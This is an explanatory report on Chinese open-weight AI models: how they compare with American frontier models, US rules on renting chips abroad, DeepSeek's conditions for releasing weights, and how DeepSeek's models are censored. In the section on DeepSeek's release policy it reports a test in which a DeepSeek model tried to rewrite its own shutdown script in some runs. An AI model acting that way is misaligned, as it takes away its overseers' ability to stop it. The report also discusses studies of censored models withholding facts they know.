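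In October Moonshot followed it with K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points. That placed it second to Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both at 53. Willison noted that no open-weight model had scored so highly against the frontier before. At the time, Moonshot offered the model only through its own service but promised to release the weights by 4 November.

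Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that, on 3 December, the Chinese open-weight model K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. American companies therefore led in closed models, but a Chinese company led by almost three months in models that anyone can download.

### What these measurements leave out

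All these figures compare publicly available models. Labs also have unreleased models, as OpenAI did with o3 when R1 came out, so the real American lead could be longer. It could shrink if American companies slow down for safety reasons. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027.

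The difference in computing power is easier to see. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it didn't have enough capacity. Releasing the weights was one way around this, since other companies could then run the model on their own chips. A lab can therefore build a model close to the frontier and still be unable to serve everyone who wants to use it.

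SemiAnalysis thought that people had done little valuable work with R1 despite its benchmark scores, but that K3 and Zhipu AI's GLM 5.3 were capable of it. On that view, Chinese models became more serious competitors after 2025, even though R1 had come closer to American models on benchmarks. Political censorship may still put some customers off.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term gap depends more on economics than on ability, because companies need revenue from AI to pay for the next round of investment. This seems right, and it means the supply of chips matters more than any single model's score.

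### The November 2026 rules on chips abroad

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could legally use chips they could not buy by renting them in data centres abroad, because the controls covered shipments of chips but not remote access. One supplier was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rented out chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. American authorities also suspected it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed.

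The Commerce Department's new rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licences for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

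The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its rating is roughly 15,800.

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same computing power, so a rented cluster of that size would be well over the limit. Splitting the work between sites doesn't avoid the rule, because the limit applies to linked data centres combined.

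Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, so the effects will not be clear before 2027. They will also depend heavily on enforcement. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, although BIS is part of the Commerce Department. Trump publicly acknowledged tension between Treasury and Commerce over Megaspeed and suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to protect relations with China.

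### DeepSeek's conditions for withholding weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that could make open-weight models a worse guide to what Chinese labs can do. The company said it remained committed to open weights, but it set conditions for releasing its most capable models. Guancha noticed the next day that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will rate each model in each area by comparing it with the best open-weight and closed models available.

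| Level in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the best open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| At or above the best open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Further risk analysis, safety measures and approval by an ethics committee |
| At or above the closed frontier | The same approval, and documented evidence of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's limits for unacceptable risk |

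DeepSeek will test models without the filters it uses on its own service, since people who download the weights don't get those filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a recent outside test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without filters and 12% with them. DeepSeek's policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and the company doesn't promise to publish its full analyses, so outsiders may be unable to check its decisions.

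The strictest condition applies only if DeepSeek catches up with the best closed models in one of these areas. If it then kept a model's weights private, the measured gap between open and closed models would grow while the American lead shrank.

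## How are DeepSeek's models censored?

DeepSeek censors its models in two ways. Filters on its website and app block some questions and delete some answers. DeepSeek has also trained the models to refuse certain political questions or to answer them with the Chinese government's position. Anyone who runs the open weights elsewhere avoids the filters, but the effects of the training remain.

### What WIRED found

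Zeyi Yang explained this distinction in *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works*, which WIRED published on 31 January 2025. Yang tried R1 in DeepSeek's app, through the American hosting company Together AI, and on a computer at WIRED.

Yang found that both DeepSeek's app and its model were censored, at a time when many people thought only the app was. When R1 was run locally, its written reasoning included an instruction to "avoid mentioning" events like the Cultural Revolution and to focus on the "positive" side of the Chinese Communist Party, according to Kowatek's *No, DeepSeek isn't uncensored if you run it locally*, a repost of a TechCrunch article.

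The byline is Yang's alone. A search found nothing that Matsakis has written or said about censorship in DeepSeek's models.

### How the filters work

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested the filters of five Chinese chatbots in March 2025. They wrote 80 sensitive questions with the help of three experts on Chinese censorship, and asked each question five times each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They also recorded the data passing between the chatbot and the browser to distinguish filtering from refusals written by the model.

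DeepSeek's filters blocked 88 of the 240 questions at least once. The language made little difference, with 35% blocked in English and 38% in Chinese. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 questions, and ByteDance's blocked only 14.

DeepSeek's service can block a question before the model sees it, after a web search, or while the model is writing its answer. The check on the question gave the same result every time. The check on the answer was less predictable because it depends on what the model writes. The question "Who is the leader of China?" is harmless, but a correct answer contains the name Xi Jinping, and the filter removed the answer in at least four of five attempts in each language.

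DeepSeek's filters usually stopped an answer only after the model had written almost all of it. The filters therefore catch many answers that the model's training allows. Users noticed this soon after R1's release. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes how R1 would reason about a sensitive question on screen, then delete everything and decline to answer.

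### What remains in the weights

Early tests of DeepSeek's models running outside its own service gave conflicting results. TechCrunch asked a version hosted by the American company Groq about Tiananmen Square and got the reply "I cannot answer". But Meyer (2025) reported in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* that a small version running on a laptop answered questions about both Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China.

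Part of the explanation is that people use the name R1 for several different models. The full model is far too large for a laptop, and the small versions are other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama, that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, left a Llama version out of their experiments because it produced falsehoods much less often than R1 itself. They suspected this was because Llama is uncensored. A test on a laptop is therefore weak evidence about the full R1.

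In 1989, Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing. Ablove and colleagues tested the question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in Chinese on DeepSeek's website, and the filter on questions stopped it in all five tests. If a related question gets through, the model starts to write an answer, but a filter on answers may then remove the text.

When a DeepSeek model runs on another company's servers or a user's own computer, DeepSeek's filters are gone and the model's answers depend on its training. It may refuse to answer, as the Groq version did, or repeat official lines, as a user's local copy did in an example from Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*. Sometimes it answers accurately.

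### The Chinese rules on generative AI

Chinese AI companies have to restrict political content under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. The measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". They ban content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, terms vague enough to cover almost any criticism of the government.

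*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, explains how the Chinese government enforces censorship of AI models. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. The regulator also audits models, focusing strongly on how they answer political questions, and can fine companies or shut them down. By November 2025, companies had registered 611 generative AI services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia.

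The measures require companies to prevent illegal content by screening it and by retraining their models, which is roughly what DeepSeek does. Ablove and colleagues argue that training alone would not satisfy the regulator, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Filtering is cruder than training but more dependable.

### How often the models refuse or mislead

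Pan and Xu's study, published in PNAS Nexus in 2026, is the most careful comparison of refusals. They asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The topics came from social media posts the Chinese government had censored, Chinese Wikipedia pages it had blocked, and Human Rights Watch reports.

When Pan and Xu asked questions in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, while the American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. A response counted as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist who was arrested. One of the Chinese models described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

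Such differences could come from Chinese training data or weaker technology instead of deliberate censorship. Pan and Xu tested these explanations and found that the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive topics. Both results suggest that the restriction is deliberate.

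The study also included a version of the Chinese model ChatGLM from before the 2023 rules took effect, which refused only 10% of the time. That is consistent with the rules having caused the refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove this. Most of the models they tested date from 2023, so the fairest comparison is between the two from 2025: DeepSeek, which refused about 36% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which refused 0% of the time.

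Refusal rates depend heavily on the test. Researchers at the University of Southern California asked R1 more than 600 sensitive questions, and it left fewer than 2% unanswered. The researchers were more worried about answers that avoided the question or repeated propaganda. ChinaFile reported that in over 11% of cases, R1's final answer did not match its reasoning or the question. This kind of censorship is harder for users to notice than a refusal.

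The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also measured censorship when it compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (30 September 2025) reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The test used a set of politically sensitive questions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

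The "four times as many" figure doesn't show how common these narratives were. CAISI also had an interest in the result, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But the academic studies found a difference in the same direction.

CAISI's later evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking gives a better idea of the scale, although its scores are not comparable with those from September. Kimi's answers to questions in Chinese agreed with about 26% of party talking points, level with R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. In English, Kimi's figure was only 7%, NIST reported.

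Other testers found that language hardly mattered. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin, and DeepSeek refused most often. The two tests used different questions and products, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but asking in English may not avoid censorship.

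DeepSeek's censorship also seems to have become stricter during 2025. China Media Project (2025) found that earlier versions of R1 often tried to answer in some depth, while R1-0528 gave more standard official phrases. From April to July, the regulator ran a campaign that made companies strengthen their political filtering. The campaign may have prompted the change in DeepSeek's model, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

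### What censored models still know

A model might give a false answer about Tiananmen because it never learned the facts. Casademunt and colleagues tested this by asking 90 questions about censored subjects and checking the answers against more than 1,500 facts. Most of their experiments used two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

One of these models gave 26% of the facts across ten attempts at each question. The researchers then fine-tuned it to be honest in general, using examples unrelated to the censored subjects, and the figure rose to 73%. Those examples contained none of the missing facts, so the model must have known them already.

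The researchers also asked the Qwen models to judge the accuracy of their own answers, which were presented as another model's work. The models did this almost as well as an uncensored model. This suggests that censorship training mostly changed what the models write, without erasing what they had learned.

R1-0528 behaved similarly. Its honesty score began below 30 out of 100, and the methods Casademunt and colleagues tried on it raised the score considerably. None of their methods eliminated false answers. They had chosen questions that often drew false answers, so these figures greatly exaggerate how often someone would meet a falsehood in ordinary use.

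### Did censorship keep Chinese models from competing?

In 2023, Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, thought censorship made Chinese models unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT", as ChinaFile recalled in March 2026. The prediction seemed reasonable at the time, when Baidu's Ernie Bot refused sensitive questions and sometimes restarted the conversation.

R1 showed that the prediction was wrong about ability. DeepSeek taught it to reason using mainly mathematics, programming and logic problems, where political censorship rarely interferes. NIST's CAISI later found DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, to be the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the leading American models. Limited access to chips is a more likely reason for that gap than censorship.

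The figures on adoption seem to conflict. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.AI stayed among the ten most-used developers on the marketplace OpenRouter in the second half of 2025. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, said 80% of the start-ups approaching the firm used a Chinese open model. Yet Ramp, a financial services company with more than 50,000 American business customers, estimated that only 0.1% of US businesses subscribed to DeepSeek.

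Both figures could be true. Ramp's figure covers businesses that pay DeepSeek, and a company that downloads the weights or uses them through Amazon pays DeepSeek nothing. Casado's figure is one investor's impression of tech startups, which are unusually likely to try new models. Ramp's economist said some businesses had tried DeepSeek and then switched to cheap American models.

Most customers probably don't care much about the censorship. Carl Franzen, executive editor of VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that businesses use AI to answer questions such as "Where is my order?" rather than questions about Taiwan. Governments that banned DeepSeek from official devices mainly cited data security.

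Yaqiu Wang, a fellow at the University of Chicago, called this attitude short-sighted. She argued that censorship affects a model's training data, so misinformation can spread into answers that have nothing to do with politics. In September 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek wrote less secure code for groups that the Chinese government disfavours, which is some evidence of an effect beyond political questions. Buyers who only want a programming assistant may therefore have a practical reason to care.

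### Do open weights make the censorship harmless?

Further training might remove the censorship. The best evidence is R1 1776, a version of R1 that the American AI company Perplexity released within weeks of the original. Perplexity fine-tuned R1 to answer the questions it had avoided. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* compared the two models on tests of general knowledge, reading and mathematics, and reported that the fine-tuning did not reduce overall performance. Casademunt and colleagues' results help explain why this can work. If the model already has the facts, the new training mostly has to stop it from withholding them.

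Other attempts have gone less well. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency tested products built on Chinese models and reported in *Guided Intelligence* that the developers had struggled to remove the official guidance. Casademunt and colleagues also cite research in which refusals in line with the party's positions persisted in "decensored" models.

Developers can find refusals and train them away fairly easily, but it is much harder to find every answer that leaves something out or repeats the government's view without saying so. A developer who tests only for refusals could miss these answers.

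Some of this slant may come from training data that developers everywhere use. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers writing in Nature had found more than three million Chinese-language documents linked to state-coordinated media in CulturaX, an open training dataset. Several American models, including versions of Claude and GPT-4, could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. DeepSeek's models refuse far more often than those models do, but removing DeepSeek's restrictions would not remove what its models learned from such documents.

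Retraining also helps only people who use the retrained model. Because the weights are open, companies with enough skill and money can reduce the censorship, and researchers can study it. People who use DeepSeek's own app still get the original model and the filters.
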